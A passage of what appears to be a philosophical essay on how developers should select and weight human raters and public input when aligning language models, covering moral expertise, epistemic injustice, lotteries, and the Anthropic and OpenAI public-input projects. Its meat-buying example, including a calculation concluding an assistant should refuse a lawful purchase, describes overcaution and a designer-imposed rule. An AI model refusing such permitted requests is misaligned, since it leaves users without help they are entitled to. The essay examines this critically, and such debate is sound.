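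Brennan's comparison with the voting age is weaker than he suggests. Everyone spends the same number of years below the voting age, so the law treats people alike over a lifetime. An exam might exclude one adult for forty years and never exclude another. Brennan answers that nearly anyone could pass with enough effort, but making that effort would be much harder for a night-shift worker than for a professor. His point about adults and children does show that Estlund's standard is very demanding. If a reasonable worry about bias is enough to reject a selection method, we would have to reject almost every way of recruiting raters, including a lottery whose winners can decline.

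Brennan responds to the worry that an exam would disproportionately exclude people from oppressed groups by arguing that the injustice lies in the oppression. Surgeons need medical degrees, and the requirement isn't unjust merely because past disadvantage has kept some people out of medical school. This reply is persuasive for surgery, because patients from those groups also want a surgeon who can operate. It is much less persuasive for judging what counts as an insult, because the excluded people have knowledge that the remaining raters may lack.

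Brennan says he doesn't know whether exams would work in practice. Parties and interest groups would try to capture them, and he suggests starting with one relatively uncorrupt American state, such as New Hampshire. A developer can experiment much more easily. It can train one reward model on everyone's judgments and another on the judgments of those who passed, then compare them on questions that neither group helped to choose. A developer also doesn't face the choice Brennan describes between two unjust systems. It can use a test of knowledge about drugs to weight judgments about drugs, without changing anyone's weight on how blunt the model should be.

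### Whether there are moral experts to find

Moral expertise is more open to doubt than expertise about drugs. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce cite a survey of more than four thousand philosophers in almost a hundred countries, most of whom believed in moral expertise. Almost 40% thought that philosophers have superior analytical skills in moral matters, and almost 50% thought that they also have better knowledge of what is right in particular cases. The respondents may be biased in favour of their own profession, and they disagreed about what a moral expert is.

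People normally recognise experts by their track record, qualifications, reputation and standing among other experts. Bina and colleagues explain why these signs work badly in ethics. Assessing a track record requires knowing which past judgments were right, and in ethics people usually disagree about exactly that. At various times people have treated priests, elders, gurus and philosophers as moral experts.

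Some philosophers therefore define expertise by how a person reasons rather than by what they conclude. G. Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu, whose account Bina and colleagues discuss, list six capacities of a reliable moral judge: logical consistency, a grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the relevant facts, willingness to revise one's opinions, understanding of other people's situations, and avoidance of bias. A developer could test at least some of these, for instance by checking whether a rater gives the same verdict when a case is reworded, or when the politician who took the bribe belongs to the other party.

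Two raters can have all six capacities and still disagree. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a treasured letter from her late father is genuine, and the evidence suggests that it isn't. One rater prefers the answer that tells her plainly, because he puts honesty first. Another prefers the answer that lets her ask again before hearing the bad news. Both know the facts, reason consistently and understand how she feels, so their scores would give them equal weight. Testing capacities like these can identify careless raters, but when careful raters disagree, it doesn't show the developer which answer is right.

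In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) distinguishes strong from weak moral experts. Strong experts know the correct moral position and can work out what follows from it, while weak experts know several positions that might be correct and can work out what follows from each. He thinks philosophers are well placed to be weak experts. On strong expertise, he argues that even if one group did have true moral beliefs more often, there is no generally reliable way to identify it.

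For a developer, weak expertise is useful mainly before the ratings begin. If a draft instruction said that the model must never help anyone deceive another person, a good philosopher would quickly notice that it rules out helping someone plan a surprise party or helping a woman hide her address from a violent ex-husband. The philosopher can point this out to whoever is deciding on the instruction without having any special right to decide. But skill at drawing out the consequences of a principle is no evidence that the principle is true, so it doesn't justify extra weight when raters are choosing between principles.

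Another tradition, which Bina and colleagues also discuss, identifies moral experts by how well they act. An experienced hospice nurse may know exactly what to say to a dying patient and be unable to explain why. A logic test wouldn't identify her expertise, but she could still show it in the usual format of preference data, where raters choose the better of two answers without giving a reason. Bina and colleagues argue that good reasoners and good agents are both experts, and often different people. They also warn that ideas of virtue vary between cultures and go out of date, so the developer's view of who counts as a good nurse may need checking too.

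Moral expertise also doesn't easily resolve disagreement about values in AI. In *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions* (2024), Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević worry that selected experts would overlook the variety of values in society, and that following the majority might perpetuate its biases. Schuster and Kilov go further in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). They conclude that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to give people enough reason, either from evidence or from political legitimacy, to accept a model's output where reasonable people disagree about morality. If they are right, reweighting raters won't supply that justification, because the developer would first need a defensible account of which raters judge such questions well.

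### Credibility and the down-weighted rater

Giving a rater's feedback a low weight can also wrong the rater. Miranda Fricker, the philosopher who introduced the idea of epistemic injustice, holds that hearers wrong a speaker when they give her less credibility than the evidence supports. Her central cases involve prejudice, such as disbelieving a witness because of the colour of his skin. She also denies that credibility is a good to be distributed like money, since giving one person the right amount doesn't leave less for others.

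On Fricker's view, a developer wrongs a rater by giving her a lower weight than her record warrants, but not by giving her a low weight if she judges badly. If a rater is right 80% of the time and a manager estimates her accuracy at 60% because of her dialect, her log-odds weight falls from about 1.4 to 0.4. She has a complaint even if the manager did the same to everyone else who speaks that way, and even if the final model is no worse. In Feinberg's terms the standard is noncomparative, because the developer can check whether it has met the standard by looking at her record alone.

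An algorithm can produce the same deficit even when no manager is prejudiced. Dawid and Skene's method did this to the four minority raters in the earlier example by treating their different view of a good answer as error. It is debatable whether this is an injustice in Fricker's sense if nobody was prejudiced. It is much harder to excuse if the developer notices that the four consistently agree with one another and lowers their weights anyway.

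José Medina, a philosopher who has developed and criticised Fricker's account, thinks that credibility is comparative. People judge speakers against one another, so giving one person too much credibility can wrong somebody else. In the earlier example, the raters Ana and Ben are each right 80% of the time. If the developer estimates Ana's accuracy correctly but thinks Ben is right 95% of the time, perhaps because he went to a famous university, Ana seems to have no complaint under Fricker's standard, since the developer is right about her. Under Medina's view she does have a complaint, because the developer gives Ben too much credibility relative to her.

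The mathematics of weighting supports Medina whenever Ana and Ben disagree. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, Ana has a 50% chance of being right when they disagree. If the developer overestimates Ben's accuracy at 95%, it calculates her chance as about 17%. So although the developer has estimated Ana's general accuracy correctly, it gives her answer to this question much less credibility than the evidence supports, which is what Fricker objects to. When Ana and Ben agree, overestimating Ben works in Ana's favour, because the developer becomes more confident in her answer than it should be.

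Part of the disagreement between Fricker and Medina disappears if we distinguish estimates of raters' accuracy from raters' shares of the total weight. Fricker denies that credibility is a limited good. That is plausible for estimates, since a developer can believe one rater is right 90% of the time and believe the same of all the others, but it is false for shares, which always add up to 100%. Training uses the shares, so giving one rater too much weight reduces the influence of the others, and a developer that audits only the raters with low weights will miss some of the people it has wronged. It also has to look for raters whose weights are too high, and could sensibly start with those who have professional titles or come from famous universities.

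In *From Efficiency to Equity*, Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025) apply Fricker's idea to reward models, but they measure prediction error rather than credibility. They calculate how often the model fails to predict each person's preferences, then compare these errors across people, for instance by taking the gap between the largest and the smallest. This helps find people whom a model represents badly, but it doesn't test whether the developer believed them too little. A rater who clicks at random will have a large error however much credibility the developer gives him. The gap also can't detect a model that is wrong half the time about everyone, since its gap is zero, so it matters that Gowaikar and colleagues also report the average and largest errors.

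Outsiders who have only the published data usually can't tell whether a particular rater's judgments counted for less than they should have. Gowaikar and colleagues found that several prominent preference datasets, including Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, don't record which person made which judgment.

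## Whether people have a right to be included

"A right to be included" can mean three things. Some people want to be raters. Some are already raters and want the developer not to discard their judgments. Others don't want to rate anything but want someone in the pool to represent people like them. Only the second group can complain that the developer gave their judgments too little credit, because it never asked the others for any. The other two groups need a different ground for complaint.

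Not everyone a model affects can be a rater. The standard recipe uses about 100,000 comparisons, so even if each rater made only one, about 100,000 people could take part, while a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. At most, people can claim a right to a chance of being selected, or a right not to be turned away by the developer for a bad reason.

Whether a rater has a right to have her feedback included depends on the role the developer gave her. A Sikh rater recruited to report what Sikhs find disrespectful has good reason to complain if the developer drops her ratings because she disagrees with the other raters. Someone who clicks at random has no grounds to object to being excluded.

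Most people would probably rather be represented than rate chatbot answers themselves, since few would enjoy the work. Representation requires that somebody with similar interests or opinions can change the result, so a diverse pool of raters isn't enough. In an earlier example, a 40% minority was well represented in the pool, but its views disappeared when the developer filtered the data for agreement.

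### Having a say in what affects one

The simplest reason for giving people a say in a decision is that it affects them. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle. Robert Nozick's well-known counterexample, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband greatly affects all four men, but none of them has a right to vote on it. Robert Goodin concluded in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything, since almost any decision might affect almost anyone.

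A woman's suitors have no vote on whom she marries, because she is entitled to choose alone. So being affected by a decision gives people a right to a say only if nobody is entitled to make that decision alone. A company is probably entitled to choose its chatbot's tone by itself, but it is much less clear that it may decide alone how a benefits office's assistant explains the right to appeal.

If a decision affects someone, the principle supports including them. Their claim is noncomparative, meaning it doesn't depend on who else is affected. But the principle doesn't support counting everyone equally. Decisions affect some people more than others, so if being affected entitles someone to a say, being affected more might entitle them to a larger say.

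*Authority, Equality and Democracy* (Marmor, 2003) has an example which suggests that people are owed more than a good decision when it affects them. George decides to take his teenage daughter Sarah skiing, and he is right that she will enjoy it. Sarah can still complain that he should have asked her. A developer that guessed its users' wishes perfectly without asking them would be open to the same complaint. However, asking Sarah would have met her complaint even if George had kept the final decision, so the example supports only consultation.

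Marmor argues for equal votes from personal autonomy, the ability to shape one's own life through one's own choices. The respect people deserve depends on the capacity in which others regard them. A conscientious colleague, for example, deserves respect as a colleague but not necessarily as a sportsman. In politics, people deserve respect as citizens, and citizens hold their rights equally, including the right to autonomy. Using that right better than others doesn't normally give someone more of it.

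He then raises a difficulty for his own argument. If someone refined Mill's plural voting until it reliably measured how well people reason about a particular decision, autonomy would be a reason against it where choosing for oneself matters more than choosing correctly. That is true of many decisions about a person's own life, but not of many public decisions.

For a chatbot, respect for autonomy favours letting users choose their own settings, rather than putting the choice to a vote, wherever each user can have their own. Mill's limit to joint concerns has the same implication. Where users have to share a rule and no answer is simply correct, autonomy alone doesn't determine how a developer should weigh people's views.

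### Equal consideration and equal power

Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, argues for equal votes from the idea that everyone's interests matter equally. As *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff, 2014) reconstructs his argument, justice requires a society to advance its members' interests equally. But people misjudge those interests and disagree about how much each one matters, so even a correct attempt to treat someone's interests equally can look to that person like contempt. People also have a very strong interest in being treated publicly as equals. A society can visibly treat them as equals by giving each person's judgment the same weight in its decisions.

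If this argument works, it supports giving people a say and making it an equal one. It also counts against weights that nobody outside the company can inspect. A rater whose weight is 0.4 can't tell whether the developer measured her accuracy carefully or just thought little of her. The earlier reply to Mill, that the public never sees the weights, doesn't help here, because Christiano thinks people must be able to see that others treat them as equals.

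Viehoff thinks the argument fails to establish a duty to obey. He argues that respecting a person's capacity for judgment means protecting it and letting her use it, and doesn't require anyone to treat her verdicts as binding. He also argues that a vote does little for her autonomy, since she gains a tiny share of control over millions of other lives and loses a large share of control over her own. He grants, however, that Christiano plausibly shows the value of democratic institutions. Whether to count raters equally is closer to that question than to the duty to obey, because nobody is asking users to obey a reward model. Viehoff's objection becomes relevant if a panel's decision is supposed to bind a developer that thinks the panel is wrong.

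Viehoff's own argument begins with marriage. Two spouses can care equally about each other's interests and have the same rights, yet one may be so much richer that she makes most of the decisions about their life together. Their marriage then lacks what he calls nonsubjection, which is roughly equal power over the relationship. Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) defends democracy on the related ground that people have a complaint against being someone else's inferior.

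Nonsubjection requires that nobody has more say than anyone else, which is possible even if nobody has any say. Viehoff accepts that flipping a coin or obeying an impartial arbitrator would satisfy it, although he sees other reasons to prefer votes, such as better decisions. So nonsubjection supports equal counting but not inclusion, whereas being affected supports inclusion but not equal counting. If a developer tossed a coin to choose between two drafts of a rule about political jokes, no user would be under another's power, but if ten designers chose the draft, they would have power that nobody else had.

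A company that sells subscriptions to some of the people in the dispute, and may face regulation depending on how the joke is received, isn't impartial in the way Viehoff's argument requires. A developer in that position can't reasonably claim to be an arbitrator outside its users' disputes, though a standards body with nothing to gain could.

Viehoff also explains why better judgment may not justify more power. Suppose two spouses want a Christian family life and one of them, a church deacon, knows far more about what that involves. They would come closer to their ideal if she made all the important decisions, but their marriage would be less equal. Viehoff allows that the quality of decisions sometimes outweighs equality, but he thinks people then still have something to regret. Similarly, the log-odds rule can be the most accurate rule and still leave some people under the power of others.

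All this assumes people whose relationship ought to be equal, but a chatbot's users may have no relationship with one another. Viehoff gives two reasons for extending the ideal of equality from spouses to citizens. First, many people now think fellow citizens should relate as equals. Second, the law regulates private relationships, so unequal power over the law would make those relationships unequal too. The second reason applies poorly to a model that helps people write birthday poems, but it does apply to some models. If a landlord and a tenant ask the same assistant whether the landlord must return a deposit, and landlords had more say in how cautiously it answers, the tenancy becomes more unequal.

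Viehoff also holds that an equal vote loses its special authority when citizens use it only to benefit themselves, because a relationship between equals depends on concern for each other. Ordinary preference data rarely meet this condition, since raters usually say which answer they like better. A developer that wants a panel's decisions to have this authority has to ask the members which rule would be good for everyone who must live with it.

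### The coercion argument

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, in *A matter of principle?* (2025), describe alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. They would align AI with principles chosen through a fair process, and they worry that imposing a single moral scheme could amount to domination. But a fair process can weigh a person's claim without giving them a vote, as a family court does with a child's, so their view seems to support representing people's claims more directly than it supports including those people as raters.

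In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether the worry about domination can show that the public, rather than moral experts, should set a model's rules. Reasonable people disagree about what is right and about whether moral questions have correct answers at all, so nobody can justify a rule by proving it correct. Supporters of democratic alignment hope to offer a political justification instead, that a rule is legitimate because the people it affects had a say in making it.

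They think the problem is coercion more often than authority. A self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed doesn't order its passenger to slow down. It just drives slower. For the argument to succeed, its supporters have to establish four propositions:

1. The people who set a model's rules can coerce its users through those rules.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure can supply a justification for it.
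4. An approach that defers to experts can't prevent the unjustified coercion.

Steingrüber and Baum doubt all four, and their doubt about whether users are coerced at all matters most in practice. Suppose a personal assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers consider meat wrong. The user can still walk to a shop or use another assistant. They compare her to the customer of a supermarket that sells only vegan food, and say that neither is coerced if she can easily go elsewhere. The user would be coerced if the assistant had become the standard way to shop and avoiding it were very difficult.

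They are right about this shopper. But switching helps her only if the other assistants have different rules, and companies that buy judgments from the same vendors, under similar instructions, may end up with similar models. Switching also helps only the person who picks the system. A job applicant can't change the model an employer uses to sort applications. Critics can dispute whether the applicant is coerced in the strict sense, but they can't argue that she could switch. So the argument is strongest for people who aren't the developer's customers, and hiring customers as raters doesn't help them.

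To show that the coercion is unjustified, supporters have to claim both that coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it and that we are too uncertain about morality to do so. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension between these claims, though perhaps not a contradiction, since people can be more certain that coercion is wrong than they are about whether eating meat is wrong.

Experts might also have a way of justifying rules under uncertainty. One candidate, from William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

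EC(a) = Σᵢ cᵢ vᵢ(a)

where cᵢ is the probability that moral view i is correct and vᵢ(a) is how good option a is according to that view. Suppose a panel of experts gives a 30% probability to a view on which helping someone buy meat scores −10 and refusing scores 0. It gives 70% to a view on which helping scores 0 and refusing scores −2, because refusing is a little high-handed. Helping then has an expected score of −3 and refusing has −1.4, so the assistant should refuse, even though the experts think there is probably nothing wrong with helping.

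The user could reasonably doubt that this justifies anything to her. Somebody chose the −10, and choosing −4 instead would have reversed the result in favor of helping. Steingrüber and Baum mention that supporters of democracy could call this the wrong kind of justification, and that objection looks fairly strong here.

Democratic procedures have a similar weakness. Any vote needs rules, such as counting everyone's vote equally, and some of the people affected might reasonably reject them. A second vote to settle the rules would need rules of its own. The coercion argument therefore assumes that people are owed equal votes and doesn't prove it. Another worry is that people who disagree deeply may agree only on principles too general to guide a model. Someone then has to add the specifics, which lack the justification that the vote was meant to provide.

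Experts could also remove the coercion, rather than justify it, by ensuring that people can always choose between systems with different rules. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone.

Steingrüber and Baum also respond to Schuster and Kilov's conclusion that RLHF and constitutional AI lack political legitimacy. They argue that this criticism confuses how to get rules into a model with who should decide them. RLHF is a technique for the first, and either experts or the public could supply the judgments. That is true of the technique, but a developer can't use it without choosing a pool of raters and, if only by default, how to weight them. The criticism therefore does apply to RLHF as companies mostly practise it.

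Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that wider participation in governing AI answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses resources in ways that create new injustices. Duplication is a serious objection where a legislature has already settled the matter. If a law says what a lender must tell a rejected applicant, a developer doesn't need a panel to vote on it. The objection is much weaker for the thousands of choices that no law covers, such as how an assistant should talk to a user who thinks vaccines are a plot.

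### Whether a lottery is enough

Since a developer can't hear everyone, it could choose raters by lot to give everyone an equal chance of being heard. In *Against Elections* (2014), the American philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that voters know too little about what their representatives do to hold them to account, which lets powerful interests capture those representatives. He proposes that citizens chosen by lot make the law instead, in assemblies that each deal with one issue and hear from experts before deciding.

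This is mainly an argument that lotteries would produce better government. It doesn't show that a chance of selection gives people everything they are owed. It also depends on the assembly having time to learn and power to decide, and a rater with three minutes per comparison has neither.

Before the draw, a lottery is as equal as a universal vote. The United States has about 260 million adults. If a developer draws 1,000 of them at random and weights them equally, each adult has a 1 in 260,000 chance of a 0.1% share of the influence. The expected share is 1 in 260 million, the same as if every adult took part. After the draw, those 1,000 people have all the influence. Viehoff can accept this if people take turns, because he cares about equal control over a relationship as a whole and not at every moment. But people don't take turns when a single panel sets rules that stay in force for years.

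If people have a claim to equal power, regular lotteries come close to meeting it. But if each person has a claim to be heard, a lottery doesn't meet the claims of those who lose, just as Taurek's coin toss doesn't save the people who lose it. The developer has an excellent excuse, since it can't listen to 260 million people. On Thomas's account, though, people still have a claim even when there is an excuse for not meeting it, and the developer should look for an easier way to hear those who lost, such as publishing the draft rules and reading the replies.

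Lotteries can also fail to represent people. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random panel of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of its members. A panel of 1,000 will almost certainly include some, and will have about 20 on average. Quotas solve this for small panels, but a developer who uses them can't always give volunteers equal chances. Suppose 900 graduates and 100 people without degrees volunteer for a panel of 100, and the quotas require 50 of each to match the public. A volunteer without a degree then has a 50% chance of a seat, and a graduate has less than 6%.

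### Anthropic's public constitution

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had members of the public write principles for a language model. A survey company supplied 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company's tools couldn't track.

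Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because an unscreened pilot had produced poor data. They assumed this wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023, but that still leaves 42% who hadn't. The screen was a small competence test, and it excluded people whom AI can still affect, such as a tenant who has never heard of a chatbot but whose landlord uses one. Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching beforehand in communities that know little about AI, which would meet these people's claim to be included better than screening them out.

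Participants used Polis, an online tool where people agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. They had to cast 30 votes before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275. Removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements too garbled to understand was uncontroversial. But the researchers also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, because the model couldn't report anything. In effect, they told the participant that this wasn't a question about the model's principles, although plenty of people would have had an opinion about it.

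The researchers then sorted participants into opinion groups by how they had voted. There were two groups, of 708 and 386 members (92 more in total than the reported sample). Each statement received a score for "group-aware consensus":

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with statement s. The cutoff was about 0.723. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74 and passes. If all of group A and 72% of group B agree with it, it scores 0.72 and fails, although its overall support is higher (90%).

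The smaller group had more protection than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The group could block any statement that fewer than 72% of its members accepted, because the formula doesn't count people equally. If both groups support a statement at the same rate and everyone votes on it, a vote in the smaller group moves the score 1.8 times as far as one in the larger group. But the protection covers only the groups that the algorithm finds. Twenty blind participants scattered across both groups could all oppose a statement and barely change its score.

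The cutoff came from Anthropic's existing constitution for its Claude models. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in that document and accepted the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They wanted to keep the two documents comparable for training, which is sensible in an experiment, but it meant the company's own text set how many ideas the public could contribute. They also merged statements that made the same point, so that repetition wouldn't give an idea more weight, and left the model to handle conflicts between principles.

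About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each document and kept everything else the same, so they could attribute differences between the models to the constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested and did equally well on language and mathematics. It also explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model declined to answer.

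On political opinion surveys, the public's model was two to three percentage points less similar to Americans in every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it more often refused to give political opinions. People who vote for an impartial assistant may not want one that expresses opinions like theirs, so the lower similarity doesn't show that the process failed to represent them. It also means a developer can't check whether people had a say by measuring how closely the model's opinions match theirs.

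The participants shaped an experimental model, and Anthropic remained free to ignore their input elsewhere. Some of their input did reach a commercial product. Anthropic reported in its March 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

*Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and asked them to react to answers rather than state principles. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each. OpenAI had picked the prompts because people might reasonably disagree about them.

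To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, the company had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the 80% figure is rough. The document leaves much open to interpretation, and earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranking model read it. Some of the agreement may therefore be between two sets of human preferences.

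OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, then a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. For example, the researcher noticed that people would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. No one asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

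The project also concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later work. This is a reasonable way to find changes that most people would welcome, but it leaves out preferences held only by a minority, whereas Anthropic's formula at least gave one minority a veto.

OpenAI's internal review was less likely to accept changes to the most basic rules. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news aggregator's summary, OpenAI rejected a proposal to allow tailored political content, even though participants favoured it, and deferred one on erotica. OpenAI explains that its reviewers considered dangers that no participant could see in a single conversation, such as mass manipulation.

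That is a good reason for caution, since voters manipulated by a machine also have grounds for complaint. But the participants never got to hear this reason and respond to it. They might have changed their minds, or suggested a limit that let a candidate draft a leaflet but not ten thousand personalised ones. A panel that met for several days, as Guerrero's assemblies would, could have had that discussion. OpenAI says more deliberation and expert input are needed before it makes more consequential changes.

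The participants were consulted, as Sarah is once George has learned to ask her. Consultation satisfies the claim that her example supports, and it may be all that anyone is owed when a company chooses a tone. It doesn't satisfy a claim to equal power, because the company kept the power to decide. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment, which it fairly calls a "public feedback mechanism".

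OpenAI has since built a dataset called CoVal from people's rankings and their own criteria for good answers. It warns that the criteria represent only the people it surveyed, and that different prompts, populations and ways of combining responses would produce different scores. Outside researchers can use the data to test how much those choices matter, including how the results change when they weight the same people's responses differently.

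## Weighting people by what is at stake for them

One reason to weight raters' responses differently is that some raters have more at stake. If a chatbot tells a joke about deaf people, most users will soon forget it, but a deaf teenager may hear it again at school. A developer who gives everyone's opinion of the joke the same weight ignores this difference.

### Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle

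Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes. A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects their interests, which include everything that helps a life go well, not only money. Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself entitle someone to more power.

The principle determines both who takes part and how much each person counts. Everyone with a stake should have some power, and no one else should have any. If stakes are roughly equal, as the two think they are in national elections, everyone should have an equal vote. A town should make the decisions that affect only the town, and a person should decide alone what to believe because nobody else has a stake in it.

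The principle's implications are less clear for Nozick's four suitors, who all have some stake in whom the woman marries. If her stake is 10 and each of theirs is 1, she outvotes all four, but eleven suitors could outvote her. To avoid this result, we need a theory of justice on which a suitor's disappointment doesn't count as a stake, or a right to choose that doesn't depend on stakes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey give three grounds for the principle. The first is equal respect. They argue that letting people with little at stake overrule someone whose home is at risk shows her less respect, and that the usual view that equal respect requires equal votes assumes equal stakes. The second is autonomy, because people have more control over their own lives if they have more power over the decisions that affect them most. The third is that weighting votes by stakes can lead to better outcomes, which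 they support with a theorem.

They accept unequal votes but reject Mill's plural voting because, they argue, knowing more doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests or the wish to promote them. Experts may still persuade voters with good reasons. They allow a possible exception where all voters have the same interests and differ only in what they know, as when raters check a dose.

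They propose a trustee for people who can't judge their own interests. A six-year-old has a stake in how a reading tutor corrects her mistakes, so she keeps her share of the power, but an adult who is likely to understand the child's interests exercises most of it. Many hired raters are in a position like that adult's. On this principle, a physician with no stake of her own can have power only on behalf of patients.

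### A majority vote weighted by stakes

The theorem concerns votes between two options, x and y. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey judge an option by the sum

W(x) = Σᵢ f(Iᵢ(x))

where f is an increasing, concave function. Concave means that the same improvement never counts for more when a person is better off, and it usually counts for less. Philosophers call standards of this kind prioritarian because they give priority to the worse off. Each person's vote then has the weight

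wᵢ(x, y) = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

If everyone votes for the option that serves their own interests better, the weighted majority always chooses the option with the higher W. This is because the total weight of the votes for x equals the total people gain from having x instead of y, as measured by f, and the total weight against it equals the total people lose. So x wins only if the gains are larger than the losses.

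Suppose a company is considering making its voice assistant talk faster. Two users would gain 1 each from quicker answers, and a third, who is hard of hearing, would lose 5. If f does not change these numbers, the weights are 1, 1 and 5. The change passes a simple majority vote by two to one, although the users would lose 3 in total. With the weights, it fails by 5 to 2.

Simple majorities can even leave everyone worse off. If each of three changes gives two users a gain of 1 and the third a loss of 5, and a different user loses each time, every change passes by two votes to one. Each user then gains 1 twice and loses 5 once, ending up 3 worse off than if all three changes had been rejected. Weighted votes avoid this. They also avoid cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, because the weighted results always follow the ranking by W.

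The choice of f can reverse the result. Suppose f is the square root, the two users who gain are very badly off and go from 0 to 1, and the third is very well off and goes from 100 to 95. The weights are now 1, 1 and about 0.25, so the change passes.

A large stake also doesn't guarantee protection. With the original weights, the third user decides alone, and the other two have no influence despite their stakes. But if six users gain 1 each, they outvote her 6 to 5. If we think nobody should have to lose 5 so that other people can save a few seconds, we need a right that holds however many people would benefit from violating it.

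Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that knowing the stakes this precisely would not let us calculate the best option without a vote, because stakes measure how much a decision matters to each person, not which option they prefer. For example, a developer may know that a change in talking speed matters most to people with hearing loss but not know whether they want it.

A developer could put these weights directly into the training loss. In the original example, the predicted probability that users prefer the faster voice would be two sevenths, so the reward model would score the slower voice about 0.92 higher, favouring the same option as the theorem. But this gap depends only on the ratio of the stakes, so it would be the same for stakes of 10, 10 and 50, even though ten times as much depends on the choice.

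The weights also have to be set for each comparison rather than for each rater. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that someone may have a great deal at stake in the choice between A and B and almost nothing in the choice between B and C. The user who is hard of hearing needs a large weight in comparisons of how fast the assistant talks, but an ordinary one in comparisons of how it tells jokes.

### What counts as a stake

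Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, agree that votes should be weighted by stakes but reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of measuring stakes. They propose that a person's weight on a decision should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests compared with everyone else's, not on her weight in other decisions or the aim of making society more just. They base this on personal autonomy, which they think requires letting people help make the collective decisions that affect them.

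They first object that extra votes for the worse off may not help them. A poor voter might support a candidate whose policies make him poorer, get even more weight at the next election and vote for her again. The theorem rules this out by assuming that people vote for what is good for them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that real voters make mistakes, and hope that good public discussion will reduce them. The objection also applies to chatbots, since a lonely user has a lot at stake in how a companion chatbot behaves but may prefer the version that keeps her away from her friends.

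Angell and Huseby also object that people disagree about justice, and weights based on one theory of justice settle this disagreement before anyone votes. The square-root example supports them, because whoever chose f decided the outcome.

Another of their objections seems to rest on a misreading. They say that on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view, someone whom a decision barely affects can have a larger stake than someone whose life plans depend on it, if the first is slightly worse off than justice requires and the second is not. But in the theorem, a person's weight is the difference the decision makes to them, so someone with almost nothing to gain or lose has almost no weight, unless f gives extreme priority to the worst off.

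Angell and Huseby argue that weighting by stakes need not favour the rich, even though a billionaire with many investments has a financial interest in many decisions. Interests don't have to be financial, they say, and poor people who could lose a site important to their way of life may have more at stake than an investor. They add that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They distinguish this from a theory of distributive justice, but it still gives some priority to the worse off, and somebody has to decide how much.

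### Measuring stakes and preventing exaggeration

To apply Angell and Huseby's criterion exactly, a developer would need to know which of each person's interests a decision affects, how strongly it affects each interest, and how important that interest is to the person. Angell and Huseby concede that collecting this information might invade people's privacy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey ask only for a general match between power and stakes, so a developer building an assistant for a benefits office could reasonably assume, without measuring anybody's interests, that claimants have more at stake than other taxpayers.

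The easiest way to find out people's stakes is to ask them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that voting sincerely is always the best strategy once the weights are fixed, but if people's own reports set the weights, people can gain by exaggerating. In the voice assistant example, the two users who want faster answers can win by reporting stakes of 3 each instead of 1. The third user then has to claim more than 6 to outvote them, and soon the reports no longer reflect anyone's real stakes.

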